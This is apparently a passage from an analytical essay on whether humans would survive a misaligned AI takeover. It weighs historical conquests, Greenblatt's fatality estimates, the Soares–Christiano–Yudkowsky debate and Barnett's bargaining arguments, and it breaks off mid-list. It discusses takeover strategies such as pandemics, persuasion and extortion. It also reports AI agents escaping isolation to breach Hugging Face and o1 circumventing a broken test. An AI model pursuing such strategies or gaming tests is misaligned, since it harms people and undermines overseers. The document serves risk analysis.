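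Other takeovers by persuasion could be very violent. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between humans who have AI advisers and humans who don't. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who won't. The AIs could lose little in such a conflict because human soldiers do the fighting and dying. Better persuasion could prevent some of these deaths by leaving fewer people willing to rebel, but it could also help an AI start larger wars between humans.

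Suppose an AI could use either a pathogen or political influence, and each would cost it 1% of what it hoped to win and give it the same chance of success. The AI would then have no reason based on cost to prefer either, although the pathogen might kill billions of people and political influence almost none. In practice, a pathogen works faster, while a campaign of influence might last for years and be more likely to be discovered. An AI might also care whether people live, or need them later.

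### Conquests and coups by humans

Human attackers have sometimes won at very little cost to themselves, and the harm to the people they defeated has varied enormously.

#### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Kokotajlo describes how the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled the city through him. When the inhabitants rebelled, the Spanish killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish were only about 1% of his army. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

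Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, just 168 soldiers, when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. The Spanish then governed through puppet rulers while they put down rebellions, and they did not completely dominate the region until 1572.

Kokotajlo's third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped draw up a plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing its strategic ports, and he had carried it out by 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

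Kokotajlo stresses that these conquests succeeded largely without support from home, so Spain and Portugal risked few soldiers. The men who took part risked a great deal, and many died. The term "low cost" therefore fits the states that gained the territory better than the soldiers who fought for it.

Some of the harm to the defeated people came from smallpox, which required no effort or resources from the Spanish. It swept through Mexico during the war and killed many people on every side. Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease, more than skill or technology, explained the Spanish victories. He replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled the capital, that it struck his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease had no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had read some history books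 since writing the post and that his overall opinion had not changed.

The dispute bears on how much the easy Spanish victory depended on the deaths. If smallpox was decisive, it made the conquest easier by killing people who would otherwise have resisted. If Kokotajlo is right, the Spanish could probably have won without most of those deaths. He thinks disease mattered more directly later, when it had reduced native populations so much that they could not compete with the arriving settlers. That harm came after the conquest, when the hardest fighting was over.

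Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can defeat a much larger one. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They are better evidence that an AI takeover could be easy than of how many people it would kill, and his post gives no death tolls.

#### The air war over Kosovo

NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* reports more than 38,000 flights, including 10,484 strike missions, and no allied fatalities. In *Kosovo After-Action Review*, a statement to the US Senate, Shelton (1999) says more precisely that there were no allied combat casualties.

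Human Rights Watch visited many of the bombed sites and concluded that NATO had killed between 488 and 527 Yugoslav civilians in 90 incidents, or about one civilian for every 20 strike missions. The Yugoslav government claimed between 1,200 and 5,000 civilian deaths, while American officials acknowledged only 20 to 30 incidents. NATO lost no one in combat whichever count is right, so we can't use its losses to judge how many civilians died.

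The comparison covers only part of the harm, because Human Rights Watch's count of civilians killed by NATO leaves out soldiers, injuries, the effects of damaged infrastructure and the killing of ethnic Albanians by Serbian and Yugoslav forces. An attacker that suffers no losses can still start or worsen violence by others. At Dubrava prison, for example, Human Rights Watch found that NATO bombs killed an estimated 19 prisoners in one attack, after which guards and security forces executed at least 76 more.

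NATO had political and legal reasons to limit civilian deaths, and these had some effect. Cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 civilians. In mid-May, after cluster bombs killed civilians in the city of Nis, the White House ordered American forces to stop using them. Human Rights Watch attributes the order to concern about civilian casualties. The order had nothing to do with danger to American pilots, who were just as safe before it.

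NATO aircraft flew at high altitude to protect their pilots, and this may have endangered civilians. Human Rights Watch examined whether the altitude kept pilots from correctly identifying vehicles on the ground, some of which turned out to be carrying civilians, but found too little evidence to settle the question. It concludes that civilian deaths resulted from choices of targets and weapons, technical faults and human error. The number of deaths did not simply rise and fall with the intensity of the bombing.

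#### Coups

A coup is closer to an AI's capture of a government from within. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) defines a coup as a forceful seizure of executive power by a faction of a country's elite that substantially changes its leaders and policies. The faction takes over the existing army, treasury and ministries, so it doesn't need to destroy them and build its own. The definition requires force but sets no minimum number of deaths.

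Officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship within a day in April 1974, and only a handful of people died. Chilean officers also seized power quickly in September 1973, but their regime killed or abducted more than 3,000 people over the following years. The speed of the seizure was a poor guide to how the new rulers would treat people.

#### Why an AI might behave differently

All these attackers were human, and conquerors usually wanted the labour of the people they defeated. The Spanish enslaved large populations, ruled through local leaders and fought alongside local armies. Much of the conquered land's value came from the people living there. That gave the Spanish a reason not to kill everyone, though it didn't protect people from disease, violence or overwork. An AI that can run farms, mines and factories with robots would have no such reason, so the survival of conquered human populations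 is weak evidence that people would survive conquest by an AI.

Human conquerors also depend on the same habitat as their victims. A settler who poisons the air or the rivers will suffer too, while an AI might need neither clean air nor food. This difference could help people in one way, because an AI might have little use for the farmland that Spanish settlers wanted. But it might want energy on a scale that no human conqueror could have used.

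NATO was also answerable to voters, courts and foreign governments it had not conquered, and public criticism could change its choice of weapons during the war. Coup leaders face a similar constraint, because they usually need civil servants, soldiers and taxpayers to keep working. After a complete AI takeover, no outside power would be left to object, and any restraint would have to come from the AI's own goals.

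### Where present systems stand

Salib and Goldstein class today's AIs as low-power, and therefore reliably controllable by humans. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner can turn off instantly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer systems can do far more. Salib and Goldstein mention Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. But they say that no current system can disable the American power grid on its own or design and manufacture a new strain of bird flu.

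Elsewhere in the article they set a stricter test for calling an AI low-power. They argue that an AI is "not so easy to control" if it could persuade people to help it, acquire resources by making promises or copy itself across the internet, and that it is probably wrong to call such an AI low-power. GPT-4 is easy to switch off, but that is little evidence of whether newer systems meet this test.

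In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them.

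Anthropic disclosed separate break-ins at the end of the same month. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

None of these incidents came close to a takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power. The agents gained access to some computers, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that they were trying to learn about their test, not to gain power over people. OpenAI could also act against its agents once it knew what they had done. Breaking into a company may have taken the agents almost no effort, but keeping control against determined human opposition would be much harder, and these systems still appear very likely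 to lose an open conflict.

The attack casts doubt on how reliable human control is. It took place between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

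## What decides whether people live after an AI has won

Once an AI has taken over, its conflict costs are in the past. Whether people survive then depends on how much the AI would have to give up to keep them alive and whether it has any reason to do so.

Suppose one AI lost 0.1% of the contested resources in taking over, and another lost 40%. Both now hold effectively all power and want to cover the planet with factories, and each would have to delay that work by a month to keep people alive. The AI that won easily has no more reason to accept the delay than the other. How much an AI lost in winning matters only if the survivors could still threaten it, because keeping them alive would then also mean guarding against them.

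### Three ways people could die

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt gives three main reasons why an AI takeover might kill people. Killing them could help the AI win or keep power, the growth of AI-run industry could destroy their habitat, or the AI could want them dead.

#### Killing to win or to keep power

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of humanity, because they would find it harder to make victory nearly certain while most people were alive. In a made-up example, starting a pandemic first might raise a weak AI's chance of success from 60% to 80%, but a strong AI's only from 99.9% to 99.95%. The weak AI has much more to gain from the pandemic, so the strong AI may kill fewer people even though its conflict costs are lower.

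Even the strong AI gains an extra 0.05% chance of winning everything, which is worth 500,000 times as much as a billionth of everything. An AI with only a faint wish to spare people might therefore start the pandemic anyway, unless it was so strong that their deaths would barely change its chances.

An AI that had won most but not all power might also kill people to protect its position. Failed takeover attempts could kill many more. Greenblatt also thinks that having many rogue AIs in different situations would make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death.

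In a forum discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader argued that an AI killing people in order to win is by far the most plausible route to extinction. In the reader's view, an AI only a little smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and once it had enough robots to do without people, releasing a lethal virus would remove all of these threats. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, and that the AI might instead be able to build up control slowly. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

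Another reader feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by hacking or faking orders, then rebuild with its surviving robots and factories. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion people dying in the initial exchange. That death toll would be catastrophic but far short of extinction. The reader conceded that his information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

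#### Industrial expansion

If an AI held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The AI's industry might boil the oceans, consume living things for energy and materials, or take the planet apart.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares makes a similar argument about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He points out that an AI would gain by harvesting plants and animals for energy whenever this yielded more energy than it used. The Sun has far more energy, but that would not protect plants and animals, because the AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

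The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks a more plausible danger is that very fast industrial growth could wreck the climate long before the AI had any use for the Sun's entire output.

Some AIs might not want to grow quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. Greenblatt doubts that this would do much to keep people alive. If several AIs shared power, fast growth would still happen if only some of them wanted it, unless the others stopped them. People could also die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs did.

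#### An active wish to kill

AIs learn from enormous amounts of material about humans, so a misaligned AI might end up with strange preferences about them. It might want to alter people beyond recognition, which Greenblatt counts as death if they do not consent. It might also harm people to threaten someone who cares about them.

Greenblatt considers all this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. Christiano also includes AIs that dislike humans or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

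### The price of sparing people

An AI that planned to spread through space would mainly lose time by sparing people. The universe is expanding, so a few galaxies pass permanently out of reach while the AI waits. But the AI would be spreading for billions of years, so a short delay at the start would lose it only a tiny share of what it could eventually reach.

Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources.

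| What the AI preserves | What causes the delay | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth as a habitable planet | More of the growth has to happen in space | Probably under a billionth |
| People in shelters | The AI pauses while it moves them to safety | Less than preserving the Earth |
| Digital copies of people | The AI scans their brains before they die | Perhaps a trillionth |

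Christiano gives similar figures. He guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. He points out that human societies would spend far more than that on many goals outside their own interests, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that most people doubt exist.

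Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, because doing so would take so little of the AI's resources. An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for human survival would accept a loss at least a thousand times larger than necessary. The same motive would do little to prevent deaths from the other causes. If killing people raised the AI's chance of victory by even a hundredth of a percentage point, it would gain a hundred times more from killing them than it would give up to spare them.

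Life could also be grim for people if an AI used as few resources as possible to keep them alive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a tiny motive to spare people might boil the oceans and destroy all other life while keeping people in a shelter. One reader of his notes observed that an AI that also valued animals would have to give up more resources, because it would need to preserve whole ecosystems.

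### Where a motive to spare people could come from

The AI might care a little about people. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around, and he agrees that an AI that felt the same way about humans would not kill them. He doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

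Greenblatt thinks developers are reasonably likely to accidentally produce AIs that care slightly about humans, even if they do only commercially useful alignment work. Humans, for example, give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, although evolution wasn't directed at this. Christiano, who has made the same argument at greater length, sees no strong reason to expect AIs to care a million times less than people do, because they learn from human writing and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. One reader objected that humans are a single example and that respect for others' wishes is a very narrow target. If AIs hit it by default, the reader argued, most of the alignment problem would already be solved.

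An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. It might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who value human survival and would trade for it. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, cooperation between parties who can never communicate. Each party works out how the other would behave and does its share because it expects the other to do likewise. For example, humans in some other part of reality who had kept control of their AIs might devote resources to what a misaligned AI here wanted, on the condition that it spared the humans here.

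Christiano describes another possibility, in which humans run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. A victorious AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to behave kindly. All of these arrangements depend on the AI taking such reasoning seriously and working through it before its industry has killed everyone.

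Trade might preserve people in a form that most would not consider survival. A reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI unsure of its future customers should store digital copies of people, because it could sell these to the widest range of buyers, some of whom might be curious collectors with no interest in what humans want. Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death, and that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources. He agreed that a paused copy that nobody ever runs counts as a death.

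### What could make a small motive fail

Greenblatt gives three reasons an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die: impatience, competition with other AIs, and failure to act on very small priorities.

A patient AI would lose only a billionth of the total value by waiting a month, but some AIs might put much less value on the distant future. An AI that valued everything half as much for each year it had to wait would lose 5.6%, which is tens of millions of times more. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would probably be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal, especially if the takeover itself would take a long time.

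Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two AIs are racing to claim the same resources, and an AI that pauses alone for a month to shelter people loses a fifth of its final share. Together the AIs lose almost nothing, since the other AI gains what the first one loses. But each has a strong reason not to pause alone, and people die unless the AIs agree to pause together. Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

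The AI might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations rarely act on minor priorities, even easy ones, because just deciding to act takes time and attention. Greenblatt considers this a plausible but unlikely failure for an AI, which might be better at handling small tasks during a massive industrial project.

### How Greenblatt arrives at his estimate

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70%.

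He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, meaning it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. This would usually outweigh impatience and the other obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. The chance of survival is then 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. AIs might also not want rapid growth, which raises the chance a little further. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

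| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

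The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. (The 5% applies only where expansion has not already killed everyone, so a stricter calculation gives about 23%.)

In the remaining 75% of cases, where some people survive, he estimates that around 35% of people die. That adds roughly 25% (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26) to the expected fatalities, bringing the total to about 50%. His other figures support the 35%. They imply that in these cases expansion kills about 16% of humanity on average, the takeover about 21%, and active wishes to kill perhaps 3%. If these causes are independent, about 36% of people die.

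All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and no experiment shows how often a misaligned AI would care about human survival. Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative and the notes low-effort. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the result depends on.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. In the forum discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on it. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered it more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and those conditions held, the AI would have at least one of them 84% of the time, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that the motives are correlated.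 For example, if humans would not give up resources to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both trade and kindness in AIs.

He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35%. He put the chance of an outcome effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If that 25% refers to expansion alone, adding his earlier figures for the other causes makes the total chance of extinction almost a third.

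### Which premises the critics dispute

#### Whether the AI would have a motive at all

Soares and Greenblatt agree that a completely indifferent AI with effectively all power would kill everyone. Soares says in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that his post does not try to show that AIs will be indifferent, but he believes they probably will be. In his view, making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, so he disputes Greenblatt's 85% figure.

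Christiano replied to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He criticised Soares for leaving out the possibility that an AI might care slightly about humans, which he considered the crux of the issue. He thought human extinction was less likely to result from AI indifference than from AIs competing with each other, weak AIs killing people during a takeover, or AIs having preferences incompatible with human survival. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment.

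(Christiano's 50% and Greenblatt's 50% measure different things. Christiano gives the chance that billions of people die, while Greenblatt gives the average share of humanity that dies. A takeover that killed three billion people would count fully towards Christiano's figure but would be well below Greenblatt's average.)

Soares also argues that survivors would be dangerous to the AI, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Shulman answered that even several superintelligent AI guards for every person would use few resources compared with the food and energy people need, and far less than a trillionth of what the AI has. This is a good answer for an AI that already securely controls a large industry, but an AI that had only just won might not have guards to spare.

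A commenter on the Redwood Research notes put the probability that an AI would care even a little about humans at 10–15% at most. The commenter attributed 1% to preferences from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans who had solved alignment elsewhere, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The commenter argued that if humanity's defeat was close to inevitable, humans would have kept control in very few places and would have little to offer in trade.

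If the AI has any interest in rapid growth, this change raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity from 25% in Greenblatt's estimate to about 90%. With a 15% chance of a motive and Greenblatt's original 20% chance that it fails, people are safe from expansion with probability 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. With a 10% chance of a motive, that probability is 0.08.

#### Whether the AI would care in the right way

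In his replies to Christiano, Soares says he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, much as humans trying to preserve nature might change it to end the suffering of wild animals. He counts this as killing us. He also finds it plausible that an AI would save records of human brains and sell them to aliens. He and more optimistic writers therefore disagree partly about which outcomes count as survival.

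*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly objects that an AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% kind. It could behave kindly for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to give humans a good future.

In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano answered that people who try to help another creature usually stop if it considers their help as bad as death, and that an AI would need only the same ordinary restraint. Soares remained doubtful, but said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

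An AI that cares a little about humans could also have worse traits. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum copy of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness would not also have a trace of human cruelty. The reader thought death might be preferable to the resulting mix. Greenblatt's figure for expected fatalities leaves out some of this harm, because people could survive in conditions as bad as death.

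#### Whether a tiny fraction is really a low price

A billionth of the AI's resources might still be an entire galaxy. But one reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about something with being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples.

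Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one of them to spare humanity. If it values human survival as much as a tenth of a galaxy, it cares about people but will let them die, however many galaxies it owns. An AI that sets aside a billionth of whatever it has for human survival would give up the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he had meant this second kind of care from the start, and that it seems fairly natural. He suggested that even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics think an advanced AI is much more likely to compare each use of a galaxy with the best alternative, in which case a small motive to spare people would usually not be enough.

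*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by MIRI founder Yudkowsky, makes a related point in response to the claim that AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would have to want to give $77 to any particular person who asked, and his wealth does not mean that he will.

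Yudkowsky says at the end of the essay that it refutes only the argument from the size of the solar system. He accepts that an AI that cared about people could support them with a small share of its resources. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt would agree that needing so little protects nobody if the AI has no motive to provide it. They disagree about whether the AI will have that motive, a question Yudkowsky leaves to a separate, longer argument.

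The essay also defends the assumption that AIs would want so much energy. Companies train AIs on harder and harder problems, and Yudkowsky argues that this rewards persistence. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was taking a hacking test when the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. It found another way to start the program and made it print the answer. This is evidence that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but it falls far short of showing that an AI would want the Sun's entire output.

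Readers of the forum copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* thought its comparison with Arnault left out something important, because people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already have. One reader compared this to the founder of a tiny company asking its wealthy new owner for a pension. Another complained that the essay did not address Christiano's argument about slight care. The essay also prompted a forum question, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, from someone who felt the dispute was unresolved.

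#### Whether a takeover would kill only some people

Greenblatt's estimate includes many cases in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. Another critic of the notes finds such outcomes unlikely and puts expected fatalities after a takeover at about 89%. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, the critic argues, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths low for a while, but deaths would rise very quickly once these collapsed. The critic also doubts that a misaligned AI would calmly weigh the downsides of sparing people, since present AIs often misbehave irrationally.

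Before assuming a takeover, the critic gives a 29% chance that all or nearly all humans die, an 8% chance that the AI kills between 1% and 99% of them, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% seems to come from counting only the first two outcomes, which total 37%, as takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the second outcome, expected deaths are 29% + 4% = 33%, and 33% divided by 37% is 89%.

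This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, although Greenblatt's definition includes them. Suppose 10 of the 63 percentage points represent such takeovers. The chance of a takeover is then 47%, and the expected fatality rate after a takeover falls to about 70%, even though the critic's forecast of how many people will die has not changed.

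## Where optimistic arguments move from the AI's costs to human safety

Some optimistic arguments draw conclusions about human safety from what an AI would lose in a war, how peacefully it could win, or how hard it would be to kill everyone. These arguments need an extra premise, which careful authors often supply.

### War is costly, so AIs will trade with humans

1. War costs both sides more than a deal would.
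2. A rational AI will therefore trade with humans instead of fighting them.
3. Humans will therefore be safe.

The costs of war give the AI a reason to prefer a deal, but people's safety depends on what the deal gives them. When optimistic arguments move from the AI's costs to human safety in their last step, they omit the premise that fighting will stay costly enough for the AI that people can always get a deal that gives them enough to live on.

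Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models, has defended the first two steps at length. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he proposes that AIs with their own goals should be able to own property and make contracts if they ask to. In the comments, he cites Fearon to argue that rational parties go to war because they fail to bargain, not simply because their goals differ. Elsewhere he has pointed out that simple economic models treat strangers as having entirely separate goals, yet rarely predict war between them. In his view, the costs of war and the gains from trade keep the peace, rather than shared values.

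Barnett often asks whether genetically engineered humans, or digital emulations of human brains, would try to seize power from ordinary people. Most people he asks expect the two groups to trade, even if the new group became far more powerful. When he asks why AIs would be different, they usually answer that the engineered humans would share our values. One commenter argued that empathy must explain some of the peace between humans. Barnett replied that people presumably had empathy in 1500, when war was more common, and suggested that people now have more to lose because of wealth and long-distance trade. But the commenter had claimed only that there would be even more wars without empathy, which the violence of 1500 doesn't refute.

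If Barnett is right about what prevents war, the restraint weakens as AIs improve. An AI that held back only because it would lose too much in a war would have less reason to hold back as it stood to lose less, whereas one that cared about people could go on caring after they had lost the power to hurt it.

#### What a deal might leave for people

Barnett says the economic models still apply when one side is much stronger. They do in that a deal remains possible as long as war would cost anything, but the weaker side's share can become tiny. If the AI's chance of losing and its cost of fighting were each only 0.01%, humans could keep at most 0.02% in the bargaining model, though they would still need as much food.

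One critic of Barnett accepts for the sake of argument that an AI would negotiate, but questions whether it would offer people enough to live on. The critic thinks that spreading pathogens, poisoning water or destroying food supplies would probably take the AI far fewer resources than providing everything people need to live. Humans could threaten to wreck resources the AI wants, but the critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons could destroy enough of them. An AI might therefore offer less than people need, and some or most of them would die under the agreement.

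The critic considers a share of 0.01%, a figure that Barnett had mentioned but had not given as his main estimate. Applied to land, that is about 15,000 square kilometres, half the size of Belgium. Farming now takes up 34% of the world's land. Even if eight billion people lived as close together as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, their homes and towns would cover about 4% of it. (The critic says over 5%, which is true only of habitable land.)

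Barnett has pointed out that people with 0.01% of the universe could be many orders of magnitude richer than they are now. But they would first have to survive until anyone could use those distant resources. The critic argues that an AI planning to spread through space would be most reluctant to give up resources in these early years, when delay would hurt its plans most.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest a better defence of the trade argument. He thinks keeping the Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of an expanding AI's long-run resources. If the AI has a 0.01% chance of losing everything in a war, avoiding that risk is worth 0.01% of its resources, or 100,000 times a billionth. It could therefore let people keep the Earth and still gain far more from peace than it gave up.

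The optimistic argument works only if peace removes the risk to the AI. An AI that expected people to attack later or build a rival AI could decide that killing them was safer. Goldstein adds that bargaining is harder because people can't see how AIs reach their decisions.

A deal can also keep the peace and still be terrible news. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but would prefer not to risk it. The AI demands 99.9% of the reachable universe, leaving humans 0.1%. *Agenda* argues that humans should prefer this to a fight they would almost certainly lose, but says such a deal would mean alignment had already failed catastrophically. If the AI largely honoured the deal, this would not count as a takeover in Greenblatt's sense.

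#### When the deal is extortion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if the people it did business with fell ill and died. It could secretly release a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would then be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would expect to gain by releasing the pandemic. AIs don't get sick, and the AI in this example doesn't count human deaths as a loss.

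By Fearon's reasoning, the two sides could do better with a deal, in which people would pay the AI not to release the pandemic. Byrnes points out that this is extortion and that the AI could come back five minutes later with a much larger demand. He adds that an AI might gain from secretly releasing a pandemic even if it couldn't openly threaten to, so there might be no deal to make.

Barnett's main answer is that most AIs would be better off living within the law. Even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would do badly if humans imprisoned it or switched it off, and it could buy paperclips if the law let it own money. But he is describing an AI with roughly human abilities, under laws that make cooperation worthwhile. In another discussion, he says an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs, might be an exception. He also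 told the critic that, if AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance of a misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5%.

Barnett therefore states much of what the bare argument leaves out. His conclusion is about AIs that people can still punish, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AIs that they can't.

#### Laws that AIs might want for themselves

Barnett also gives a reason for peace that doesn't depend on humans being able to fight back. If many AIs held power, each would want secure property, and robbing humans might make other AIs worry that they could be next. He compares this with how societies treat people over 80. Younger people could take their savings, but they expect to grow old too, and a government that robbed the old would frighten everyone else. AIs may expect to become obsolete when newer models arrive, so they would have a similar reason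 to protect the weak. Humans could live on investments and pensions arranged in advance.

Other commenters doubted that AIs would extend this protection to humans. One argued that people would eventually have nothing to trade and no leverage, and that the materials in their cities would be worth more than their labour. Another suggested that AIs could agree among themselves to take what humans owned and divide it.

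Barnett's defence depends on how easily AIs could make an exception for robbing humans. If a law against theft worked only when it covered everyone, humans would benefit from it. But people have often respected property within their own group while taking it from outsiders. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico broke their treaties with local allies without giving up the property rights of Spaniards. It would be at least as easy to write a law that distinguishes humans from AIs as one that distinguishes Spaniards from their allies.

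### The argument from today's unequal powers

The economist Garett Jones has suggested that today's inequalities of power are evidence that superintelligence won't destroy humanity. Some countries and organisations could already crush others but usually trade with them instead. This is a version of the same argument, based on history rather than the bargaining model.

One reply to Jones explains this restraint by pointing out that human work produces most of the value in a modern economy, while natural resources and machines account for less. If the United States conquered Mexico and killed its people, it would destroy most of what made Mexico valuable and lose an important trading partner. Occupying the country and forcing its people to work would be difficult and expensive.

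If AIs could do all human work, wages would fall to the cost of running an AI, and people would have to live on income from their property, which is much easier to take than their labour. A conqueror could then replace Mexico's population with copies of its own AIs, keep the natural resources, and go on trading with the territory much as before.

The reply shows that conquest would become more profitable, but it doesn't show that conquest would happen. Kuwait in 1990 owed its wealth mainly to oil, which an invader could take without needing the population. Iraq invaded, and a coalition of other states drove it out the following year. People who lived off property in a world of powerful AIs might likewise survive if they had protectors able and willing to defend them.

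*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* also draws on the natural world. It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up helping each other, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other, and that there is no reason to expect humans and AIs to be different. But each of these outcomes depends on the stronger agent's circumstances. It helps the weaker agent in exchange for something useful, and it avoids conflict if it could get hurt. If it ignores the weaker agent, that agent is safe only as long as it isn't in the way.

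### A very capable AI could win without violence

1. A very capable AI could take power without killing anyone.
2. It would therefore kill few people while taking power.
3. Few people would therefore die because of the takeover.

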